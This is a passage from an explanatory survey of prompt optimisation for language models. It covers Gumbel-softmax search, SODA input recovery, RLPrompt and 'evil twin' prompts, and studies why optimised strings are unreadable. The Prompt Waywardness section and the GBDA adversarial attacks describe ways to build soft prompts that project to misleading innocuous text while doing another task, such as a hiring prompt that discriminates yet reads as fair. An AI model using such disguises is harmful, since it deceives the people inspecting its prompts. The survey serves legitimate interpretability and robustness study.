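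Rounding in this way can still fail badly. Suppose we add a token C at (1, 1.6) to the example, with a loss of 9, the same as A's. A blend of half A and half C has the embedding (1, 1) and a loss of 0 because their errors cancel out, so a search over blends will give A and C a probability of 0.5 each and B a probability of 0. Rounding keeps only A or C, so the errors no longer cancel out and the loss is 9, although choosing B would have given a loss of 1.

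Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used random noise to make such blends less attractive. They were looking for small changes to a text that would make a classifier mislabel it, but the technique is general. Their method, GBDA, stores a score θ for every token at every position. At each step it adds random noise g to each score and computes the weights

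πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the Gumbel-softmax, named after the distribution that supplies the noise. T is a temperature. When T is high, the weights are spread over many tokens. When T is close to 0, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest noisy score, and the noise has the convenient property that each token wins as often as its probability under the scores alone. The search lowers the average loss over many such draws.

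In the example, suppose that A and C have equally high scores and B has a very low one. At a low temperature, about half the draws are nearly pure A and the other half nearly pure C, so the average loss is close to 9. If B had the high score instead, the average would be close to 1, so minimising the average loss now favours B. At a high temperature, many of the draws are mixtures of A and C whose errors partly cancel again, which makes the loss misleadingly low.

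At a very low temperature, the weights are almost one-hot and hardly respond to a small change in the scores, so most draws give a gradient near zero and the search receives little guidance. Any practical temperature is a compromise that leaves some mismatch between blends and real tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a text sampled at the end may fail even when the search has lowered its loss, so they draw several texts and test each one until one works or they reach a limit. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports trying Gumbel-softmax to train a model that writes prompts, and finding that such methods generally did worse than an indirect loss based on example prompts.

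Projected gradient descent on the simplex is another way to search over blends. The simplex is the set of all lists of probabilities, which have no negative entries and sum to 1. A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so the search replaces the result with the closest valid list. This projects onto the simplex, not onto a token as elsewhere. Suppose a step gives three tokens the entries 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.4. The closest valid list is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, found by subtracting the same amount from every entry, here 0.15, and replacing anything negative with 0.

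Unlike the softmax, this procedure can give a token a probability of exactly 0, and repeated steps can remove all but a few tokens from a position. That makes it easier to see which tokens are still possible. However, the procedure doesn't rule out the blend of A and C, which is a valid list with a loss of 0, so nothing moves the search away from it.

The most successful recent search over blends is SODA, the method from *GPT, But Backwards* that did far better than both GCG and PEZ at recovering inputs. SODA stores scores and converts them into probabilities with a softmax at a fixed temperature, without adding noise. After every step, it runs the model on the top-scoring token at each position and stops if those tokens reproduce the output. It also shrinks all the scores slightly towards zero at each step, which presumably keeps the search from committing to a token too firmly. At regular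 intervals it clears the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and at longer intervals it restarts from new random scores.

These details matter more than the use of probabilities. Without the shrinking, the recovery rate fell from 79.5% to 20.0%, and without the clearing of past gradients it fell to 44.2%. A search over probabilities with none of SODA's other changes recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% for free vectors. Replacing vectors with probabilities therefore appears to have helped only by making the other changes possible.

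SODA's success also depends heavily on input length. With TinyStories-33M, the small model used for the main comparison, SODA recovered every input of up to three tokens, 66.0% of eight-token inputs and 13.6% of ten-token inputs. With the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered 0.2% of ten-token inputs.

There is also reason to expect worse results when the aim is to design a prompt. In a recovery test, some string of real tokens is known to reproduce the output exactly, so there is a point with a loss of 0 that needs no rounding. The same is true of the experiments by Słowikowski and Majewski. In prompt design, the best blend may be much better than any text, as in the example with A, B and C. The search then has to find a good compromise, and SODA's results don't show that it can.

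### Prompt Waywardness

Projection can also be used to interpret a soft prompt, rather than to produce text that performs the task, in the hope that the nearest tokens explain what the prompt does. The nearest tokens that Lester and colleagues found gave this idea some support. Khashabi and colleagues tested how misleading such tokens could be.

The Prompt Waywardness hypothesis is that, for any task and any piece of text, some soft prompt projects to that text and does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text could be an instruction for another task or a line of code.

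To find such prompts, they added a second term to the loss. If p is the soft prompt, t the embeddings of the chosen text and N the number of tokens, the new loss is

task loss + γ‖p − t‖² / N,

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of vectors. The first term rewards success at the task, and the second penalises distance from the text. The constant γ sets the balance between them, and a value of 0.01 worked well throughout. The search started from the embeddings of the chosen text and ran for 2,000 steps. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts of the same length from the same starting points with γ set to 0.

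They used GPT-2 Large and 62 texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They trained prompts for each text on five tasks with three random seeds. To read the result, they took the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with each vector, and measured how many words matched the chosen text:

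| Task | Accuracy without the second term (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Word overlap with the chosen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 labels (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

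An overlap of 94% or more usually meant that one word differed. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy but projected, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another sorted film reviews into five grades but projected to a short C++ function.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was close to 100% and the loss of accuracy was small. Disguising prompts was easier with larger models. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and by only 0.2% with the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

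Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts that projected to them. These prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, as did the prompts that projected to irrelevant text. If the nearest tokens had much to do with how a soft prompt works, the prompts that projected to correct descriptions should have lost less.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, every token has a region around it in which all vectors project to that token. In the example with only A and B, A and the soft optimum at (1, 1) both project to A, although the loss is 9 at A and 0 at the soft optimum. If a different task had its soft optimum at (2, 0), that point would project to A too. Second, a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so even a small region contains vectors with very different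 effects. A soft prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has almost 18,000 numbers to adjust, and the second term in the loss only encourages the vectors to stay near the chosen text.

This experiment deliberately searched for misleading soft prompts, so the results don't show how often ordinary prompt tuning produces one. Lester and colleagues found that when they started vectors at the embeddings of the answer words, those words often remained among the nearest tokens after training. Because of waywardness, this is weak evidence about what the vectors do, since a vector can change its effect without leaving the region where it started. But answer words also turned up near vectors that had started at random, which the starting point can't explain. The nearest tokens can evidently offer clues, but a reader can't tell from the tokens alone whether a clue is genuine.

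*EmbedGrad* (2025) uses gradients to adjust the embeddings of an existing prompt, and finds that they stay closest to their original tokens while the prompt becomes more effective. The paper concludes that the prompt's core meaning has not changed. This conclusion needs more support, because the vectors in Khashabi and colleagues' Waywardness experiments also stayed closest to their original tokens while the model did an unrelated task.

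A better check, which Patel and colleagues suggest, is to give the projected text to the model and compare the outputs or task accuracy with the soft prompt's. They also suggest measuring the distance between the soft prompt and its projection but, as with A and B, the nearer token can be the worse substitute. The check matters most when the person who supplies a soft prompt has an interest in how others read it. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants. The prompt might discriminate against a minority even though its projection describes a fair assessment.

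Waywardness also affects searches for text that is both effective and readable. If a search scores the soft prompt on the task and its projection on readability, it can score well on both by finding vectors that perform well on the task and lie near a fluent sentence about something else. Khashabi and colleagues point out that a search over probabilities has the same weakness, because a blend of tokens is also a point in embedding space. PEZ avoids this by measuring the task loss on the projected tokens, so text scores well only if it performs well on the task itself.

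## Why the highest-scoring string is usually unreadable

AutoPrompt, GCG and PEZ search in different ways, yet all three tend to return strings that people can't read. PEZ measures the loss on real tokens throughout, so converting vectors into text at the end does not fully explain its gibberish. There are at least four plausible explanations, which could all be true at once. They lead to different predictions, so experiments can give some idea of how much each one matters.

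### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the task loss contains no term for readability. If a sentence and a meaningless string give the wanted output the same probability, they have the same loss. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) describes this in Bayesian terms as a missing prior. If so, any search that uses only the task loss can return gibberish, with or without gradients, and adding a term for readability should help. But this explanation is incomplete, because a search without such a term could just as well return a sentence, and it rarely does.

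The highest-scoring string may usually be unreadable because unreadable strings far outnumber readable ones. Almost every string of tokens is unreadable, and so is almost every string one token swap away from a sentence, so a search can end on an unreadable string even if such strings score no better than readable ones. If this is the cause, a search that starts from a readable prompt should lose readability within a few steps. A search that can choose only among plausible tokens should return fairly readable text, even if its loss has no term for readability.

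Unreadable strings may also be better than readable ones at producing chosen outputs. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) points out that language models respond to seemingly garbled prompts, even though they learn mainly from readable text. Training does much less to control a model's behaviour on text unlike its training data, so some strange inputs may have extreme effects. In that case, unreadable strings should score higher even when a search tests equal numbers of readable and unreadable strings. If the effects are accidents of one model's weights, the strings should also fail on other models.

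Most searches fix the number of tokens in advance, so each token used for grammar leaves one fewer to act as a cue, a word that pushes the model towards the wanted output. A five-token string without grammar can use all five tokens as cues. A rare token might be an especially strong cue because it appears in few contexts. If this explanation is right, the strings should contain recognisable words related to the task, in no sensible order, and readable prompts should score as well when they are allowed to be longer.

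### Counting strings and swaps

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, strings of ten tokens. If about 50 tokens would make sense at each position, then about 50¹⁰, or 10¹⁷, of these strings are readable, which is only one in 10³⁰.

The figure of 50 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If 500 tokens made sense at each position, still only one string in 10²⁰ would be readable. Length has a larger effect. With 50 plausible tokens per position, each extra token makes readable strings a thousand times rarer.

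For a search that changes one token at a time, the swaps available at each step matter more than the full set of 10⁴⁷ strings. A readable sentence of ten tokens has 10 × 49,999, or about 500,000, neighbours that differ from it in one token. Of these, 10 × 49, or about 500, are still readable. The true number is probably lower, because a replacement has to fit the words on both sides.

So about one swap in a thousand keeps the sentence readable. If the same is true of the swaps that GCG shortlists, a batch of 512 contains about half a readable swap on average, and about 60% of batches contain none. When a batch does contain one, GCG keeps it only if it gives a lower loss than the other 511. For readable swaps to make up even half of the swaps that lower the loss, they would have to be about a thousand times as likely to lower it as unreadable ones.

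The search can make a sentence unreadable more easily than it can make it readable again. After one bad swap, it can restore readability only by changing the same position to one of about 50 tokens, which is one in 10,000 possible swaps. After bad swaps at two positions, no single swap can restore readability.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues took the answers to 371 trivia questions and used GCG to search for questions that would make a small Llama model give those answers. Some runs started from random tokens. Others started from a fluent question written by a second model, which they had trained to work backwards from answers. The fluent starts led to more fluent results, but these were still far less fluent than the real questions. With either start, the model gave the answer a higher probability after GCG's strings than after the real questions. One string from a fluent start, about racing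 drivers, begins "whoafka most professionalül driver", and parts of an ordinary question are still visible in it.

### A toy model of the best string

The count shows that most strings are unreadable, but the best string could still be an exception. To see how likely that is, suppose that each string's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that higher scores are better. The chance that a single draw exceeds a high value x is roughly e^(−x²/2). Among N draws, the expected number above x is therefore about N × e^(−x²/2), which falls to 1 at

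x = √(2 ln N).

This is roughly where the highest of the N scores will be. For all 10⁴⁷ strings it gives 14.7 standard deviations above the mean, and for the 10¹⁷ readable ones it gives 8.8. (The formula runs slightly high. More exact values are 14.5 and 8.5, which leaves the gap almost the same.)

For the best readable string to match the best string overall, the average readable string would have to score about 5.9 standard deviations above the average unreadable one, higher than all but about one in 500 million unreadable strings. That is a large advantage, but much smaller than the 10³⁰ ratio of unreadable to readable strings might suggest. Because extreme scores are so rare under a normal distribution, multiplying the number of draws raises the best score very slowly, and a moderate advantage in average score can make up for a huge difference in numbers.

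Most of the model's assumptions are false. Scores are not independent, because changing one of the ten tokens often changes the output only a little. If they were independent, searching by small changes would be no better than guessing. The strings therefore provide far fewer than 10⁴⁷ independent chances at a high score, and the true gap may be much smaller than 5.9.

Scores also have a ceiling, because the loss can't fall below zero, and many strings may come close to it, including some readable ones. There is also no reason to expect readable and unreadable strings to have the same average score. An accurate description of the task presumably scores considerably higher than a typical unreadable string, although most readable strings, such as "The train was late again this morning", have nothing to do with the task. And a real search never gets near the best of 10⁴⁷ strings, since a typical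 GCG run tests about 128,000.

A weaker argument requires neither a normal distribution nor independence. A string counts as good here if it reaches some chosen loss. Even if every readable string were good and only one unreadable string in 10²⁹ were, the good unreadable strings would outnumber the good readable ones by ten to one. A search that picks among good strings without regard to readability would then usually pick an unreadable one. This holds even if the best readable string is as good as any string can be.

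### Searches that use no gradient

The gradient could make the strings even less readable. GCG and AutoPrompt rank replacements by g · e′, which tends to be larger in magnitude for tokens with longer embeddings, so their shortlists might favour unusual tokens. If that were the main cause of gibberish, searches without gradients should return more readable strings.

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched at random, without a gradient, for a good separator, the short text between an input and the model's answer (often "Answer:"). For each of nine text-classification tasks, they drew 160 strings of random tokens, scored them on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on other examples. They then did the same with 160 phrases that a language model had generated without being told anything about the task.

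Across eight models, the best fluent phrases had 12% higher accuracy than "Answer:" on average, in relative terms. The best random strings were only about half a percent behind. For film reviews on GPT-2 XL, the best random string was "cancell BlakesteamappsGr" and the best phrase was "In December, I".

Lu and colleagues also counted how often a separator beat "Answer:" at sorting news stories by topic. Depending on the model, 21% to 71% of the random strings did so, compared with 15% to 47% of the fluent phrases, and the random strings did better on all four models tested. In the toy model, the best strings from two samples of 160 should score equally well unless one kind of string has an advantage, and fluency by itself gave no clear advantage here.

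This doesn't mean that a relevant instruction has none. The fluent phrases were mostly irrelevant, and each prompt contained a worked example that showed the model what to do, so the model needed little information from the separator. A sample of 160 also can't rule out that a few unreadable strings are extremely good.

Lu and colleagues report a similar pattern for arithmetic word problems, but with weaker evidence. The average random separator scored 37.8%, about the same as the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" at 38.3%, while the best of 160 averaged 47.3%. The individual scores are all consistent with tests of 64 questions. If they chose the best separators using the same questions they reported scores on, luck could account for much of the improvement.

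A search that improves its guesses is a closer comparison with GCG. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, built one using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and learns from a numerical reward. It works as follows:

1. A small network, called the policy, writes a prompt one token at a time.
2. The task model runs on a set of inputs with this prompt attached.
3. A formula converts the task model's outputs into a reward.
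4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that prompts with high rewards become more likely, and returns to step 1.

The policy combines a language model, distilGPT-2 (82 million parameters), with an added network (3.1 million). Training changes only the added network. The gradients that train it pass through the policy but never through the task model, so the task model could be behind an interface that returns only outputs.

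For text classification, the reward is based on the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. This gap is multiplied by 200 if the model's answer is correct and by 180 if it is wrong. If the correct label has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4, the reward is 40. If those probabilities are swapped, the reward is −36. Averaging the reward over all the training examples discourages prompts that make the model give the same label every time.

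The other main task was to rewrite Yelp reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. Here the reward was higher when the new sentence kept the content of the old one and had the right sentiment. The score for this task multiplies ratings for content, sentiment and grammar, and averages the result over all sentences. All the optimised prompts below had five tokens:

| Prompt | Film reviews, RoBERTa-large (% correct) | Rewriting reviews, GPT-2 XL (score out of 100) |
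|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 82.8 | 53.4 |
| Random tokens | not tested | 34.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | not tested |
| RLPrompt | 92.5 | 61.4 |
| RLPrompt, likely tokens only | not tested | 46.7 |

AutoPrompt did much worse here than in its original experiments, where it reached 91.4% on film reviews. Deng and colleagues gave each method only 16 labelled examples per class, and say AutoPrompt's approximation is unstable with so little data. The handwritten prompt for film reviews was also very short. A longer written instruction scored 89.0%, closing most of the gap with RLPrompt.

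RLPrompt doesn't use the task model's gradient, but its strings are as odd as those from gradient searches. One prompt for making reviews positive was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The rewriting prompts had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2, about five times that of guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. A search can therefore produce gibberish without the task model's gradient, though the gradient may still contribute to the gibberish in searches that use it.

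The bottom row of the table comes from a more direct test of the explanation based on numbers. Deng and colleagues kept the same reward, which had no readability term, but let the policy choose only among the 20 tokens GPT-2 ranked most likely at each point. This restriction alone reduced the average perplexity from 254,000 to 82, and the search returned much more readable prompts, such as "I love my life (".

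Restricting the search also lowered the score from 61.4 to 46.7. This may be because the restricted search had only 20⁵, or 3.2 million, strings to choose from, compared with about 3 × 10²³ for the unrestricted one. Even if readable strings were just as good on average, the best of such a small set would probably be worse.

The handwritten prompts better show how well readable text can score. Deng and colleagues tried three, which scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4. The best one introduces the original sentence and then continues, "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive". The best string from RLPrompt scored practically the same, at 62.8. RLPrompt sampled tens of thousands of prompts to find that string, while Deng and colleagues wrote only two of their prompts for the experiment and took the best one from earlier work. A relevant instruction evidently does have a large advantage before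 any search begins.

That instruction is also 15 words long, three times the number of tokens RLPrompt could use. This fits the idea that a fixed length favours compressed cues, and some of the strings fit it too. When the task was to turn modern English into Shakespeare's, one prompt began "Measure-Psal Sanskrit thereto". The phrase is ungrammatical, but "Psal" is most of "Psalm", and "Psalm", "Sanskrit" and "thereto" all suggest something old.

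The optimised prompts for classifying film reviews often contained words like "absolutely", "totally" and "downright". Deng and colleagues tried "Absolutely" on its own, just before the blank that RoBERTa fills with "great" or "terrible", and RoBERTa classified 91.7% of the reviews correctly. That is nearly as good as with the optimised prompts, and "Absolutely great" is readable. Adding more such words didn't reliably help. "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 92.7%, but GPT-2 Large scored 73.8% with it, compared with 87.8% for "Absolutely" alone.

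Other strings are harder to explain as cues. RoBERTa sorted news stories with 80% accuracy when given the prompt "imentariesariesaryary", about the average for RLPrompt on that task. Perhaps the fragments resemble "commentaries", but such resemblances are easy to find after the fact for almost any string.

Deng and colleagues found that their prompts often kept much of their effect when moved to another model, even between fill-in-the-blank RoBERTa and left-to-right GPT-2. Prompts from small models tended to work on larger ones, but those from large models often did much worse on smaller ones. This transfer suggests that at least part of the effect comes from something the models share, possibly patterns in their training text, and not only from accidents in one model's weights. All of these models date from 2019 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to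 current models. In the rewriting task, handwritten prompts generally did better than transferred ones on the two largest GPT-2 models and worse on the smaller ones, which suggests that the advantage of gibberish may shrink as models improve.

### The comparison with images

Researchers had a similar problem earlier with neural networks that classify images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to find an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels along the gradient. Without constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that mean nothing to a person. To get recognisable images, researchers blur the image between steps, shift or rotate it slightly, or use a separate model of what real images look like.

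For images, the gradient seems to be part of the cause. Many image networks shrink their internal grids from layer to layer, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Filtering these patterns out can lead the search to a different result, even though it doesn't change which images score best. Text has no pixel grid for such patterns to form in, and RLPrompt shows that gibberish also appears when the search doesn't use the task model's gradient.

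Research on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer, offers another possible parallel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes can exploit real patterns in the data that people don't perceive. The paper defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after each image is given the small change that lowers y × f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

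They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A photo that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

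With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photos correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must have contained information that also helps to identify real cats.

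Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If something similar holds for text, some unreadable strings may reflect real regularities in language that people don't notice, and a search limited to readable text would miss them. RLPrompt's strings transfer between models, which is compatible with this idea. Ilyas and colleagues also expect adversarial examples to transfer, because different networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data.

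In images, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than the pixel changes suggest. "Measure-Psal Sanskrit thereto" might be a textual counterpart, since it looks random until the reader knows the task.

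The parallel with text is loose, however. The definition of a non-robust feature depends on changes too small for a person to see, but a token can't be changed slightly. An altered photo of a dog still looks like a dog, whereas a GCG string usually doesn't resemble any readable original. The relabelling experiment therefore can't show that "imentariesariesaryary" reflects a real pattern in news stories.

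The simplest remedies for noisy images don't work for text. Blurring removes much of the noise because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Neighbouring words in a sentence need not resemble each other, so a search for readable text needs a much better model of which words go together.

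## What the strings contain and how models process them

Deng and colleagues found that "imentariesariesaryary" helps a model sort news stories, but it is hard to tell why from the string itself. Researchers have learned more by changing such strings one token at a time and measuring how the output changes. This is most informative when they can also make the same changes to a readable prompt that has the same effect as the string.

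### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) start from a readable prompt and search for a different string that makes the model respond in the same way. They call the result an "evil twin" because it has much the same effect as the original prompt but people can't read it.

The search needs a measure of how similarly two prompts behave. After any prompt, the model gives each possible continuation d a probability. If p\* is the readable prompt and p is the candidate, their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

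KL(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average is over continuations that the model writes after p\*. The divergence is zero if both prompts give every continuation the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the readable prompt and 0.5 each after the candidate. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

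A real model has too many possible continuations to include them all, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 from it and averaged over those. The first term in the brackets is the same for every candidate string, so minimising the divergence means finding the string that makes those 100 continuations most probable. This objective is an ordinary task loss, and they used GCG to lower it.

Most of their experiments used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the 100 continuations and asked what prompt might have produced them. It suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the evil twin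 than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These factors build up over all the tokens in an answer, so the difference at any one token is much smaller.

The experiment shows that gibberish can imitate a readable prompt more closely than a sensible paraphrase such as GPT-4's question does. It can't show that gibberish works better than readable text, because the best readable prompt is the original, which has a divergence of zero by definition.

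Over 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the evil twins contain recognisable words. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which includes "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", the Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess for this prompt included neither "two" nor "ways", so the search must have found those cues itself.

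Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable by subtracting γ log P(p) from the loss, which penalises prompts to which the model assigns low probability. (The term is printed with a plus sign in the paper, which would reward such prompts.) The resulting prompts were more fluent, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original about 70% of the time. Separately, they removed almost half of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text. This made no clear difference to the divergence, so fragments like "тик" are probably unnecessary.

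### Deleting tokens

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, by three of the same researchers, examines evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some are base models, trained only to continue text, and others were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers also trained their own small model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories for young children. Its tokeniser had a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words and punctuation marks, so the researchers did not have to guess what word fragments meant. After discarding twins with a divergence above 10, they had 2,043 for this model and between 532 and 1,156 for each of the others.

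They measured the influence of each token by deleting it and calculating the divergence between the full string p and the shortened one p₋ᵢ:

influence of token i = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ).

One of the TinyStories prompts was "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." Its evil twin begins "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete" and ends "mitten show puzzle!" The twin's most influential tokens are the exclamation mark (14.04), "Timothy" (2.55) and "Pete" (0.70). In the original prompt, the full stop has an influence of 17.82, "Bob" 1.07 and "picture" 0.94. So the model relies on similar tokens in both prompts. Presumably the final mark leads it to start a new sentence, and the first word gives the story a character, though a different one in each prompt.

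Across the models, one token usually had far more influence than the rest, and most had very little. In the base models, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the most common type at every lower rank. In the instruction-tuned models, nouns were the most common type at every rank. The original prompts also depended mainly on punctuation and nouns.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues used a stricter test in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They took passages from Wikipedia, let a model continue each one, and used a version of GCG to look for ten-token strings that led to exactly the same continuation. They collected 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B. One includes "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

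They then deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, and the average loss was 2.6 tokens out of ten. Digits, punctuation, code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the deleted tokens were there only because the search had to fill ten places. So a fixed length doesn't always force a search to pack a cue into every token, although one explanation for gibberish assumes it does. But searches with fewer than ten tokens usually failed to find the continuation, so the spare tokens may have helped the search.

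The last token could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common there as pairs from ordinary text. In the film example, an opening quotation mark naturally introduces a critic's verdict.

Readable prompts also contain many tokens that are unnecessary for the model. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same procedure to the original Wikipedia passages, they could delete 61% of the tokens on average. The passages were about four times as long as the strings and so had more expendable tokens, but the procedure also removed at least one of the last ten tokens in 95% of them. What remained often read like a telegram or an unstructured list of words.

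### Why the tokens are rare

Evil twins use a wider range of tokens than ordinary text, in which a few words such as "the" come up constantly. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* measures this with normalised entropy. If a collection of prompts contains K different tokens, and token i makes up a share qᵢ of the total, the normalised entropy is

−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ / log K.

This equals 1 when all K tokens are equally common and approaches 0 when one token accounts for nearly everything.

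| Model | Original prompts | Evil twins |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level TinyStories model | 0.710 | 0.897 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.799 | 0.934 |

The tokens in the evil twins were also rarer in the models' training data. The paper suggests that a model may not have learned to handle rare tokens properly, so these tokens could get a stronger signal during the search. That would fit the idea that unreadable strings work because of gaps in the model's training.

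A simpler explanation is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that fills some positions with arbitrary tokens from its shortlist will pick many rare ones, even if they have no special effect. The paper compares token frequencies in the twins with those in the original prompts and the training data. Comparing the twins with strings of random tokens would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

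### Replacing tokens

Some tokens have to be present even though it hardly matters what they are. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried replacing each token in their shortened strings with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Tokens had an average of 303 such replacements, but half had 15 or fewer. They call tokens with many such replacements "fillers" and tokens with few "key tokens".

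The replacements for a key token tended to be related to it, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Replacements for a filler token often had nothing in common. The four researchers also marked by hand the tokens that seemed important for the continuation. These had a median of 2 replacements, compared with 15 for the others. But the researchers could see the continuation while marking them, so the result doesn't mean that a person could read one of the strings and predict what the model would write.

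A replacement sometimes changed the continuation in a way that made sense. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one string turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether this was typical by looking at the roughly 3% of cases in which a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. The effect is real but fairly weak, and it was measured only in this small, selected group of replacements.

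Melamed and colleagues expected many tokens in their evil twins to be dispensable, but replacing each of the first six tokens with the unknown-token marker generally changed the model's behaviour more in the evil twins than in the original prompts. The two results are compatible, because a filler can have hundreds of good replacements without the unknown-token marker being one of them. Measuring the whole distribution of continuations is also more sensitive than checking whether the most likely one stays the same.

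### Changing the order

The order of the tokens in these strings matters, which suggests the strings are more than collections of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. The average was 0.03, or 0.06 when the last token stayed in place. The original passages scored no higher, at 0.02 and 0.03.

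They think this may be because the strings contain short sequences that belong together, such as the pieces of a single word. There is also some evidence of order between neighbouring tokens. Of the pairs that occur in the Pile in either order, 60.5% appeared in the strings in their more common order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Melamed and colleagues measured the change in KL divergence after shuffling, and their results differed by model. With Pythia models, the original prompts were more sensitive to order than their evil twins in nearly every pair. With Mistral-7B, the original was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs, and with Vicuna there was no clear difference.

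Token order also matters for strings that AutoPrompt finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) tested ten-token prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On CommitmentBank, a collection of short texts, shuffling the tokens reduced average accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%. On a second collection, the prompts scored only 37.7% before shuffling, slightly better than choosing at random among the three labels, so there was little accuracy to lose.

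Ishibashi and colleagues also tested a handwritten prompt, which consisted of three punctuation marks, after fine-tuning the entire model to use it. Shuffling the prompt reduced accuracy on CommitmentBank only from 95.1% to 92.7%, and deleting all three marks left it at 94.6%. We can learn little about natural language from these results, because the prompt contained no words and the model had been trained on it.

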